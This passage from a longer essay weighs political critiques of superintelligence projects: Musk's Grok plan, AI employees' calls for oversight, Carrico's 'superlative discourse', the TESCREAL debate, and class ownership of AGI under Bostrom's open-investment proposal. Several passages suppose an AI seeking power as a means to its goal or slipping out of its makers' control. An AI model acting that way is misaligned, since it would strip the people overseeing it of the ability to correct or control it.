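Elon Musk has told the public roughly what he plans for Grok, an AI trained in some of the world's largest data centres. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes the plan as building a superintelligence that values truth and will therefore keep humans alive as a useful source of it. This summary is hostile, and Musk might put the plan better. Yudkowsky was appalled that AI scientists had not all shouted Musk down, but even if they had, they would have had no power to stop him.

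Employees of AI companies have also complained about the lack of outside control. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and need not tell the public much of what they know about the risks of their systems. They added that until governments provided that oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept many of them quiet.

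Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its AI systems approached human ability. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned the following month and wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

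| Episode | Authorisation | Disclosure | Answering for conduct | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's plan for Grok | Absent | Present, in outline | Critics objected, but could impose no penalty | Only through a law or a court |
| The employees' letter | Absent | Partial, because of confidentiality agreements | Weak, according to the letter | The signatories had no such power |
| Resignations | Absent | Present, from people on their way out | OpenAI replied, but faced no penalty | The critics removed themselves |

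None of these companies has authorisation, unless its customers and investors can give it. They did choose to deal with the company, but someone who pays for a chatbot consents only to using it and cannot consent to a risk of extinction on a neighbour's behalf.

The companies do best on disclosure, and probably better than a small institute would have. A large workforce includes people who disagree, talk to reporters and resign publicly, whereas a dozen friends who believe they are saving the world might keep quiet. But much of this disclosure depends on individual employees acting on their consciences, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from speaking.

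A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers even after releasing it. Yudkowsky's programmers could not have done this, since they would have given up control at launch. But the company still decides whether to withdraw the model. Governments could pass laws or go to court, so outsiders still have a power of removal that they would lose under a singleton, though they did not use it in these episodes. Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, he would be fired and replaced. If so, the owners can remove a leader for being too cautious, and the public has no similar power over a reckless one.

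Resigning in protest is a poor substitute for removing the person in power, because that person stays. A resignation may slow the work or alarm the public, but it also leaves fewer people inside who are inclined to tell outsiders what is happening.

A company that thought its strongest model too dangerous to sell could keep it for internal use. This might protect the public from some dangers, but it would weaken accountability. Customers can refuse a product on sale, and journalists and independent researchers can test it. Outsiders would know about an internal model mainly from what the company or its former employees chose to disclose.

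## Whether talk of superintelligence weakens democracy

Hibbard and Hughes objected to what the Singularity Institute meant to do, but Dale Carrico thought talk of superintelligence was already doing harm, whether or not anyone ever built it. In his view, people who discuss technology mainly as a road to superintelligence make it harder for everyone else to decide about technology democratically. He said this was true even of people who sincerely believed in democracy and were hurt to hear it.

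### Effects that nobody intends

Carrico called this way of talking superlative discourse. Its promises are superintelligence, superlongevity (lives of a thousand years or more) and superabundance (an end to scarcity). In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) compared these promises to the traditional attributes of God. He matched superintelligence to omniscience and superabundance to perfect goodness, and treated superlongevity as part of a wider promise of omnipotence. He argued that futurists inflate ordinary public questions, turning network security into Friendly AI, access to healthcare into immortality, and the welfare system into machines that make everything almost free.

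He defined superlative talk more fully in Amor Mundi's *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007). Such talk focuses on an ideal distant future at the expense of futures that grow out of present problems. It gives technology the kind of significance that people once found mainly in religion. It also encourages listeners to identify with a particular future when they should be deliberating about it. His argument about democracy, which he defined as the idea that people should have a say in the public decisions that affect them, depends mainly on this last feature. People who identify with one future will find it hard to treat it as a proposal that others may change.

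The futurist Jamais Cascio tried to restate the idea more simply in the comments. Enthusiasts say that nanotechnology will end water shortages because people could cover the deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate seawater. Cascio replied that better machines would not solve the political and economic problem of access to water, and that the plan would fail its first environmental review. Another commenter answered that nothing rules out technical solutions to political problems, so people have to examine each case. That seems right, but Cascio's point still holds where water exists and some people are keeping it from others.

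Carrico insisted that he was not accusing anyone of opposing democracy. Anissimov had often taken the criticism as a personal insult, and in Amor Mundi's *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007) Carrico told him that this was a logical mistake. A doctor who describes every illness to her patients as an emergency may believe firmly in informed consent, but they will sign whatever she hands them. One can object to how she talks without doubting her principles. Carrico thought unintended anti-democratic tendencies were at least as troubling as open hostility to democracy, because a reasonably healthy democracy soon marginalizes its open enemies.

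Carrico, a rhetorician, relied on close reading, which can show what conclusions a way of talking makes easy to draw but not how many people draw them. A claim about how such talk affects listeners also needs evidence from them. For example, a researcher could give one group an article about superintelligence and another an article about ordinary software, then ask both whether experts should make decisions without a vote.

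### Six tendencies and a request for names

In *The Singularity Won't Save You*, Carrico (2007) listed six reasons singularitarian arguments would appeal to the political right. He expanded the list in *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (Amor Mundi, April 2008) and applied it to superlative talk in general. A pseudonymous commenter, "bambi", answered every item.

| The tendency, in plain words | Where it fits best | Bambi's answer |
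|---|---|---|
| Talk of extinction and accelerating change supplies excuses for bypassing democratic politics | Friendly AI | Any warning can do that, including warnings about global warming |
| A focus on security, software and robots helps to justify military research | Futurism at large | True, but militarists will use any argument at hand |
| Constant images of apocalypse resemble authoritarian fearmongering | Friendly AI | "Spot on", though the fears would restrict only AI and nanotechnology research |
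| "We" must save the world, as colonial powers claimed a duty to civilise it | Friendly AI | Greens and every other political group think this way |
| The majority is ignorant or irrational, so experts must decide | Friendly AI | Everyone with a minority view thinks a majority is wrong about something |
| Business words such as "innovation" and "competitiveness" pass for neutral descriptions | Futurism at large | Carrico's strongest point, but a case of tone-deafness and not of malice |

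Carrico aimed all six at singularitarians in 2007, so he would probably dispute the middle column. But the Singularity Institute was funded by private donations, and Yudkowsky worried about extinction far more than about competitiveness. Consultants and companies use the language of markets and modernisation more than singularitarians do.

Bambi asked Carrico to name transhumanists who had advocated getting around democratic politics, apart from some crank on a mailing list whom everybody ignored. Bambi suspected that Carrico gave no examples because they would look foolish. Carrico admitted that the request had "a certain undeniable force". He was drawing on thousands of remarks he had come across in more than fifteen years of watching the movement, and he feared that any one example would start an endless quarrel about whether it was typical. He proposed a public wiki where critics could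 collect examples. He also wrote that a critic should find the level of generality at which the criticism is most forceful and stay there. That advice is better suited to winning an argument than to finding out whether the criticism is true.

He could have made a stronger case by quoting Yudkowsky, who had denied any "divine right of democracy" and dismissed whatever AI rules Congress might adopt. Those remarks came from the movement's central figure and fit the fifth item well, though they don't establish a tendency. The argument that an emergency justifies building a superintelligence without permission fits the first item.

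The items about fear have a more serious problem. Carrico exempted real dangers, such as climate change and the spread of weapons, from his complaint. Whether a warning about AI is fearmongering therefore depends on whether AI is dangerous, which the list does not establish. A commenter raised this with him in September 2007, just after Carrico had written in the same discussion that ridicule is a perfectly appropriate response to the ridiculous. The commenter wrote that it "doesn't count" to show that singularitarian beliefs are dangerous if one first assumes that they are false, and asked why they were false.

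### Anissimov's answer, and his later book

In October 2007 Anissimov asked Carrico who he would be to question the result if a majority voted to fund self-improving AI and molecular manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. Carrico replied that he would be "a democratic citizen with an independent mind and a right to free speech". Anissimov said he had put the question badly and had meant only that a democrat has to live with results he dislikes.

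His main answer, which was better, was that enthusiasts would show they had no intention of circumventing democratic politics if they lobbied the public and won its support. Democratic societies would then guide how people used the technologies. If they rejected the technologies altogether, that would be "another legitimate decision".

This statement of his own intentions directly meets the first item on Carrico's list, but it fits less well with other things he believed. In the same comment he hoped that not too many people would take self-improving AI seriously, since more projects would increase the danger of a rogue machine. He presumably meant programmers rather than voters, but a public campaign reaches both. A society's refusal would also protect it only if every other society refused too. Richard Jones, who directed a British research project on nanotechnology, doubted that the majority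 would ever form. He knew of fairly strong public support for medical uses of nanotechnology, but in his experience people generally did not react well to superlative rhetoric.

Carrico said in 2007 that he tended to take Anissimov's word that he was an ardent democrat. But in *A Critique of Democracy*, Anissimov (2015) called democracy one of the worst forms of government. He argued that it rewards politicians for taking what they can now at the expense of the future, that it produces demagogues and debt, and that voters' biases reinforce one another, so a handful of competent officials would make better decisions. He thought societies were most stable under "benevolent authoritarian leadership". According to Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), an article from the left, he had already left Yudkowsky's institute, where he was media director, in 2013.

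The book shows that a person can move from one set of ideas to the other, and that Anissimov's assurances in 2007 were a poor guide to what he would write in 2015. Carrico's supporters might take it as proof of his claim, but it doesn't show that the first set of ideas led Anissimov to the second. None of the book's nine main points mentions AI, and people who have never heard of the Singularity make the same complaints about voters and public debt. Carrico's claim was also about the effects of talk by people who remain democrats, so Anissimov's case isn't a proper example of it.

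A single biography is weaker evidence than a comparison between people who took superintelligence seriously and similar people who ignored it, counting how many in each group later turned against democracy. Yudkowsky had read the same mailing lists as Anissimov, yet Viewpoint Magazine quotes him as "actively hostile to neoreaction". The wider evidence is disputed. *Reliable Sources*, an essay debated on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes neoreactionaries and the rationalists (the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better) as distinct groups that did not much like each other. One reader replied that the essay understated the link between neoreaction and LessWrong, the rationalists' website. Even a close link would not show which way the influence ran, or whether the site simply attracted people who enjoyed forbidden arguments.

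### Facts and values

Carrico's most useful opponent was a pseudonymous commenter, "Utilitarian", who summarised Carrico's position in ten points under the Amor Mundi post *The Superlative Summary* (2007) and agreed with several of them. Utilitarian accepted that words like "immortality" and "post-scarcity" describe things nobody is ever likely to achieve, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglect politics, that many transhumanists give too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists, and that libertarian dogmatism was common in their circles. Utilitarian then tried to sort the remaining disagreements into those about technology and those about values.

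Another critic on the page called projections of how soon anyone could build a superintelligent AI "extremely, extremely dubious", and Utilitarian asked for a number. The critic saw no point in giving one, but then recalled a man on the SL4 mailing list who claimed to have nearly destroyed the world one Christmas by trying to write an AI. The critic put the chance of an amateur doing that at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed about the amateur but thought a serious project with exceptional people had better prospects, and offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions.

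Carrico refused to discuss dates or feasibility until someone persuaded him that the believers knew what "intelligent" meant. In the same reply, he said the chances of two routes to advanced AI were so close to zero that comparing them was a waste of time. He can't reasonably give that estimate and also refuse to discuss feasibility.

A survey would not settle some of their other disagreements. Utilitarian accepted Bostrom's argument that reducing the risk of extinction should come before almost everything else, while Carrico gave more weight to present problems. They also valued democracy differently. Utilitarian suspected that when Carrico accused people of ignoring politics, he sometimes meant that they had considered it but did not share his view that democracy is good in itself as well as for its results. Someone who values democracy only for its results has no reason to keep it if a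 benevolent machine would govern better, while someone who thinks people are entitled to a say would object however well the machine governed.

Carrico's answer about extinction was milder than his posts, and Utilitarian could have accepted most of it. Carrico had no objection to democratic deliberation about risks, including existential ones, but he objected to experts who borrowed the language of terrorism and national security, which he thought helped to concentrate police power and enrich military contractors.

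### Worry and certainty

Hughes also found something religious in the movement, but he didn't share Carrico's doubts about the technology. In his September 2007 talk to singularitarians, he said that machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years. He admitted that he had probably started to believe this at twelve, and not for entirely rational reasons.

His criticism was about millennialism, the expectation that a sudden transformation will replace the present order with a perfect one. He did not look down on it, and said he had utopian and apocalyptic sides himself and that fear for his children's future had moved him to work for arms control. He objected when the impulse distorted people's judgement. If he pressed singularitarians, they would concede that the Singularity might be a catastrophe, then say that everyone should go full speed ahead anyway.

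They replied that atomic war is also a real possibility, and nobody calls it apocalyptic to worry about that. Hughes agreed, and said that people who worry about atomic war can engage with it seriously by supporting diplomacy and arms control. But he considered it a bias to be certain that the war is coming, or to expect "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" to solve the world's problems.

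This test is better than a list of resemblances to religion because it concerns what people do with a belief. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, a later essay, compares fears of superintelligence with the biblical war of Gog and Magog, which comes before redemption. The likeness is real, but it doesn't show that the fears are unfounded, since people who feared nuclear weapons also used the imagery of Armageddon, and those weapons worked.

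Certainty is not always a sign of bias, since a doctor can be certain that smoking causes cancer. Yudkowsky is now far more confident of catastrophe than Hughes thought healthy, but he also wants an international ban, which is the kind of public policy Hughes recommended to people with such worries.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader argument of this type in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hold views close to Extropianism and look forward to settling space. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute,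 DAIR, much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence rests on values that go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

Globaia, a site that summarises the paper, adds that not everybody associated with these ideologies accepts all of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close their own views are to them. Like Carrico's thesis, then, this one allows that an engineer can help to advance a programme she has never heard of. But Carrico criticised a way of talking, while Gebru and Torres describe a group of movements with shared origins, so they have more history to cite but also risk being wrong about more people.

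The most thorough reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan grants that the label clarifies what opponents in the AI debate have in common. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to shape the future. A medieval peasant would see similar agreement between Republicans and Democrats, who both think that citizens should choose their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres turns the shared premises of a conversation into a single creed, and treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held the rest.

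This is a strong objection to using the label to predict what people will do. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so on the most important policy question, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

Brennan is less consistent about what the disagreement is over. At one point Brennan treats it as a disagreement about facts, in which people who believe that AI might kill everyone in thirty years worry about AI, people who don't believe it worry about climate change, and philosophy has little to do with it. Near the end, Brennan contradicts this by saying the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Utilitarian's way of sorting the issues works better here too, because the danger of AI is largely a factual matter and the attraction of a posthuman future is not.

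Torres objects that these movements raise funds, advise governments and cultivate influential people. Brennan replies, much as Anissimov did, that every social movement does so. That is a fair defence of campaigning, but it doesn't cover what a movement's members do once they run the companies, which depends on who owns them as much as on the members' ideas.

The blog Third Bit (2026) presents Peter Thiel as the clearest example of TESCREAL politics, citing a 2009 essay in which he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The remark is hostile to democracy, but Thiel was writing about freedom for a libertarian audience, so it is better evidence of his own views than of the effects of discussing superintelligence.

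In the conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) finds a mix of science fiction, religious longing and corporate interests in research on existential risk. Grba's best point is that people who hope to align AI with human values tend to write as if human interests were compatible, when many conflict. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This argument fails because the usual worry is that the software would seek power as a means to its goal, since power is useful for almost any purpose.

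### What origins can prove

Hughes, Carrico, and Gebru and Torres all trace belief in superintelligence to something disreputable, whether religious longing, fear of death or eugenics. Such origins don't make the belief false, though readers can easily conclude that they do. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statistics the idea of correlation, which is still sound when cancer researchers use it. Utilitarian pointed out that the same motives lead people to take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics, but only antibiotics cure infections.

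The origins of a forecast do matter when it rests only on the forecaster's word. If a man terrified of dying predicts, without giving reasons, that medicine will abolish death in his lifetime, his terror is a good reason to discount the prediction. Once he gives reasons, other people can check them, and his state of mind matters much less.

They can also be a useful warning about values. Carrico argued in 2013 that nobody can simply enhance a human being, because every enhancement is for somebody and some purpose, and has drawbacks. Anyone who knows what eugenicists meant by "improvement" will be quicker to ask who chooses the purpose. Gebru and Torres mainly write about the values behind the race to build AI, so their critics can't dismiss the thesis just by pointing out the fallacy, though nobody can predict from the history of eugenics what a machine will be able to do.

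### Robot Gods in 2026

Carrico also made a separate technical argument. He thought that AI researchers had a shallow idea of intelligence, which ignored its social and bodily sides, and that the brain was "much more like a gland" than like a computer. In 2013 he wrote that if their assumptions were as misguided as they seemed, faster chips would no more produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of abacuses would. He had told Anissimov in October 2007 that in twenty years "Robot Gods" would still be on the science fiction shelves, next to "utility fogs", imaginary swarms of microscopic robots.

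The twenty years end in October 2027. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and more than a billion people use it. Nobody has announced a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and utility fogs are still fiction, so Carrico may turn out to be right about what will be on the shelves. But his reasons have held up much worse, because his argument gave people no grounds to expect machines to do as much intellectual work as they now do.

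In that exchange, Anissimov forecast that AI and molecular manufacturing would both attract more and more funding and support. He was right about AI, but molecular manufacturing never attracted comparable money. He had also imagined a majority deciding to pay for the research, whereas most of the money for advanced AI came from companies and their investors without any electorate voting on it.

In August 2009 Carrico wrote on Amor Mundi that no serious scientists or policy makers shared the movement's preoccupations, and that its aspirations had no definite effect on anyone's conduct beyond showing which group they belonged to. Neither claim is true now. People with such aspirations founded some of the leading AI companies, and a US congressional commission has recommended a crash programme to build AGI. He was more perceptive in April 2008, when he warned that these marginal groups could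 become far more dangerous if they found the right funding or organisation, and said he could already see signs of it.

His political argument doesn't depend on the technical one. In 2007 he wrote, "Without good democratic politics even Robot Gods would not 'save us'," and that could be true however capable the machines become. Hughes expected the machines to arrive and still wanted them under democratic control. If anything, the argument matters more when the machines work, because there is more for people to have a say in.

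Carrico's complaint that futurists distract people from real problems is much weaker now that AI is one of those problems. The charge of fearmongering requires evidence that particular warnings are exaggerated. The concern about the military looks stronger than it did, because the commission modeled its proposal on the Manhattan Project, though rivalry with China might have produced the same proposal without singularitarians.

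The claim that talk of extinction supplies excuses for bypassing democracy also holds even if the danger is real, since a real danger makes a more persuasive excuse than an imaginary one. But people have used the same talk for the opposite purpose. In the 2024 open letter, AI company employees cited the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for more outside oversight, and Yudkowsky now cites extinction as a reason for governments to pass laws.

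## Class and the ownership of the machine

A machine that served humanity would have to serve both employers and employees, and Marxists doubt that the two share an interest. Socialists define class by people's place in production, above all by whether they own productive property or live by their labour. CEV would have given every person equal weight, but it took no account of who owned the machine.

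The objection has three premises. The first is that owners and workers have opposed interests in automation, because owners save the wages that workers lose. The second is that whoever owns the first superintelligence will decide what it is for. The third is that its owners will be capitalist firms and their investors. If these premises hold, a system that its makers call friendly will serve only the class that owns it.

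The class critique needs some qualification. Employees also benefit from cheap medicine, and many own shares through a pension, so their conflict with owners is mainly over how to divide the proceeds. Owners will not decide the machine's purposes if nobody can control it, or if its makers deliberately give up control of it, as Yudkowsky planned to do. Capitalist firms own the leading AI projects today, though Hibbard expected the US government to take such projects over.

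Critics also mean different things by the conclusion. Some mean that the builders may put the outlook of their class into the machine without noticing. Others mean that even an unbiased machine may earn money only for its shareholders. Still others mean that even the owners may not be in charge, because competition for profit determines what they build. A reply to one of these charges may not answer the others.

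### The builders' idea of humanity

Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists assume a universal "humanity" and ignore the capitalist economy in which their technologies are emerging. They usually describe enhancement as an individual choice and measure it in things like lifespan and IQ, which leaves out who sells it and what happens to people who can't afford it. Thomas judges the movement by values that two of its leading writers, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, claimed for it, such as inclusivity and plurality, and concludes that these values can't be achieved under present-day capitalism. Thomas grants that technoprogressives like Hughes are more aware of the problem.

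This sort of bias can affect people who are trying to be impartial. Thomas quotes a 2013 doctoral thesis in which Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Beckstead was estimating effects on the distant future, not what anybody deserves. But an AI whose designers reasoned like this would tend to favour people who already benefit most from the economy, even if its design made no mention of class.

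Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, look for bias in the fiction that AI's builders read. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis have all praised Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation in which benevolent machines called Minds run everything and nobody has to work. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels help the industry's leaders justify a two-stage story in which human-level AI first throws people out of work and superintelligence later brings abundance. They pay particular attention to Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does evil to bring about good. A reader who misses Banks's irony can take this as permission to harm people for the sake of a future paradise.

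Someone's taste in novels is weak evidence of how their machine will behave. Plenty of socialists love the same books, and Boucher and McAvan themselves say that science fiction has influenced the industry without determining what it does. But the comparison does highlight a difference that matters to socialists, which is that the Minds are citizens of the Culture and nobody's property, whereas shareholders own the companies trying to build something like them.

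Yudkowsky answered charges of bias by saying that a good design builds in neither libertarianism nor socialism. Any politics would have to come from the people whose wishes the machine predicted. This would be a good answer if the predictions were right, because it requires the builders to distrust their own opinions, as the critics do.

A neutral method can still favour one side. CEV, as Yudkowsky first described it, made changes easier to block than to bring about. Suppose most people would mildly prefer to share out the ownership of industry, but the tenth who own it would firmly oppose this. Under that rule, the machine might well leave ownership as it is, and the owners would get their way even though the rule is neutral on socialism. Yudkowsky came to doubt the rule, and the owners might change their minds on reflection, but workers could not count on either.

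### Three times the output and half the wages

A machine could be free of bias and still make its owners rich at everyone else's expense. TIME quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asking what good greater efficiency is if only shareholders get the savings.

Suppose that an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Machines then triple output to 300, while the share going to wages falls to 10 per cent. Workers now earn 30, half as much as before, and the owners receive 270. A falling wage share does not always hurt workers, since wages would have stayed at 60 if the share had fallen only to 20 per cent.

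Now suppose a public fund owns a third of the capital and pays its income to the people who live on wages. The fund receives 90, which brings the workers' total to 120, twice what they had at the start. The private owners still get 180, four and a half times their old income. A much smaller fund would keep workers from losing income, but restoring their old 60 per cent share of output would take more than half of the capital.

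| Capital owned by the fund | Wages | Paid out by the fund | Workers' total | Private owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 | 270 |
| One ninth | 30 | 30 | 60 | 240 |
| One third | 30 | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| Five ninths | 30 | 150 | 180 | 120 |

With a third of the capital in public hands, both classes end up much richer than they began, which might leave them nothing to fight about. Both outcomes depend on the enormous growth in output. If output rose only to 120 and the wage share still fell to 10 per cent, wages would be 12 and the fund would add 36. Workers would then have 48, less than they started with. The fund could get its third by buying shares before they became valuable, or the government could take them by law, which the owners would resist.

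Wages can fall like this even if most people keep their jobs. A translator who now corrects a machine's drafts for half the old fee still has a job, so she would not appear in a count of layoffs. Boucher and McAvan mention projections of 30 to 40 per cent unemployment among white-collar workers in the decade when companies bring in AI. But they doubt that AI will permanently replace human mental work, and expect it to make that work much cheaper. They cite the Marxist scholar Christian Fuchs, who found that the number of employees in the world rose from 2.3 billion to 3.4 billion between 1991 and 2022, despite automation. The world's population grew at about the same rate, so the figures suggest only that automation did not shrink the proportion of people in work.

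Boucher and McAvan also thought AI was nowhere near working on its own. AI agents now often complete programming work by themselves that would take a skilled person a day, so replacement is a more serious possibility than they thought.

### What a dividend does not restore

Nick Dyer-Witheford, a Marxist who writes about digital technology, raised a problem that a public fund would not solve. He told Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism* that the issue is perhaps powerlessness more than joblessness, and he predicted "a labor force without force".

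The same example shows what he meant. Before automation, a general strike would have stopped production and cost the owners their whole income of 40. Suppose that after automation a strike stops only a tenth of output, equal to the share that goes to wages. Output falls by 30, but the owners also save 30 in wages, so the strike costs them nothing. A dividend of 90 makes the strikers much more comfortable, but it doesn't make the strike more effective.

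A dividend does help workers turn down bad jobs, or hold out longer against employers who still need people. Voting also gives people power. Pensioners cannot strike, but governments are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. A dividend might be equally safe as long as elections decide who governs. But AI that replaced soldiers and officials, as Davidson feared, could let a government ignore election results. Workers would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, however generous the dividend was.

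Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, thinks that companies could gain "corporate sovereignty", meaning the final say over how people organise their lives, outside the reach of democratic government. He builds on Joshua Barkan's argument that states give corporations the rights of citizens without the responsibilities. Profits from AI could then pay for independence from the state. Davis's examples are Google's self-sufficient barges, the investor Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any country's territory, and Google co-founder Larry Page's funding of research into privately owned cities.

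Davis argues that a wish to live for ever drives all this. A corporation can outlive its members, and he says its executives hope to live on too by merging with their machines. This fits Ray Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity much better than Yudkowsky's, and Davis offers little evidence that the wish determines what companies build. His examples of independence are also weak. No artificial island has become a country, and an AI company is exposed to governments because it needs electricity, chips and courts that enforce its contracts.

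The argument is stronger if it doesn't rely on immortality. If a state comes to depend on a company for its army, tax collection and economic growth, the company doesn't have to leave the state. The government would find it hard to take a third of the company's shares, or to keep them if the company objected.

### Shares for anyone who can afford them

In 2005, Bostrom argued that a singleton founded in advance could share the benefits more fairly than a winner would. This is a good answer to the problem of unequal income, because people are more willing to share a prize before they know who will win it. But the founders would probably be governments of very unequal strength, with their own ideas of fairness. An agreement to share would also need someone strong enough to enforce it once the singleton existed.

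Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes a more modest proposal. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home country's government, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. He describes the plan as basically the status quo, but closer to its ideal form, and says he does not hold it with great conviction. Its main attractions are that courts already know how to enforce property rights, that rival countries could invest in the project instead of racing against it, and that it could start without a treaty.

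Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares his plan with an American government project by using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The figure for the world's wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 per cent of humanity and everybody else would get nothing. (When a small group shares everything equally, the coefficient is one minus the group's share of the population.)

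This is a fair point against American nationalisation, but it does not answer the class objection. Under nationalisation, each American would get about 24 times the world's average share, whether they ran a company or cleaned its offices. Under open investment, if everyone invested in proportion to their wealth, the richest 1 per cent would get nearly 50 times the average, since they own almost half of the world's wealth. Open investment would therefore replace an advantage for one nation with an advantage for the rich. A fund that belonged equally to everyone alive would have a Gini coefficient of zero. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive plans are conceivable, such as a project run by the United Nations, but he thinks that people who now hold power and money would probably not agree to them, which a socialist would say is the problem.

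His figures have limits too. The wealth data come from reports published in 2022 and 2023, and nobody precisely measures share ownership worldwide. The figures also describe who could invest in general, not who owns AI. In mid-2025, when Bostrom wrote, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, though a few people held the controlling stakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private, and mainly large institutions could hope to negotiate a direct stake in them.

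A public fund could own enough shares to receive a third of the company's profits and still have no control over it. In one version of the plan, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while founders and other key parties held shares with 1,000 votes each. If the public owned a million ordinary shares, founders with 1,001 of the special shares could outvote them while holding about 0.1 per cent of the company. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread.

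The plan's protections for investors should worry a socialist most. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be tempting political targets, because they may make huge profits, employ few people and get the blame for mass unemployment. He wants political and economic elites to own shares partly so that they will oppose confiscation. Governments would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. The company could keep some of its data centres abroad, and a group of foreign countries could hold keys to shut down its American data centres if the United States government broke its promise.

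These measures would work as well against an elected parliament that wanted to put a third of the shares into a public fund as against a president who wanted to seize the machine and rule with it. They also bring the company a little closer to the independence Davis feared, although the government would keep the power to ban dangerous products and halt development.

Bostrom does suggest ways to include people who have no savings. Charities, religious organisations and national investment funds could buy shares on their behalf, and governments could tax the profits. He also considers a future so rich that how the wealth is divided hardly matters. Someone who ended up with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by giving up one galaxy. He doesn't rely on this, since nobody knows how generous people would be after such a change, and some would still want to have more than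 others. Depending on such generosity would also leave everyone else living on gifts that the givers could stop.

Open investment would probably reduce builders' bias somewhat, because a company with shareholders in a hundred countries would hear from more kinds of people, though it would hear most from the rich.

### When the owners are not in charge

Some critics think that the owners follow orders as well as give them. Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from an example of Musk's, reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). An AI whose job is to pick strawberries keeps improving itself, and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that corporations already behave like this, pursuing a single goal regardless of the harm to everybody else. In his view,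 the technology billionaires imagined a superintelligence that would stop at nothing because they would stop at nothing themselves. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his phrase for the result, "a devil in their own image".

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agreed that companies resemble a superintelligent AI. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships are valuable, he argued, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could similarly understand human values and ignore them. Alexander objected to using the resemblance as evidence that fears of AI are absurd, since the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants does not prove that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. He also pointed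 out that the fears came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took them up.

Alexander was right about the logic, though several of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's purpose, which was to criticise capitalism. One of them argued that if the most likely builders of a superintelligence are companies that care about little except money, then making companies behave better is part of making AI safe. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports that Chiang later also argued that the idea of an AI improving itself without end becomes less plausible the more closely one looks at its assumptions.

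Chiang's comparison has an important gap, because a corporation can act only through people, who may strike, resign, leak documents or refuse an order. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, argue that AI could remove this dependence on people. Their title comes from a line Marx wrote in 1844 about workers who had lost control of what they made and how they made it. By "capital" they mean wealth that has to keep making a profit, which puts pressure on everyone who handles it, including the rich people who own it. A factory owner who keeps her staff instead of automating will lose her customers to a rival who automates, and then her business will close and her staff will lose their jobs anyway.

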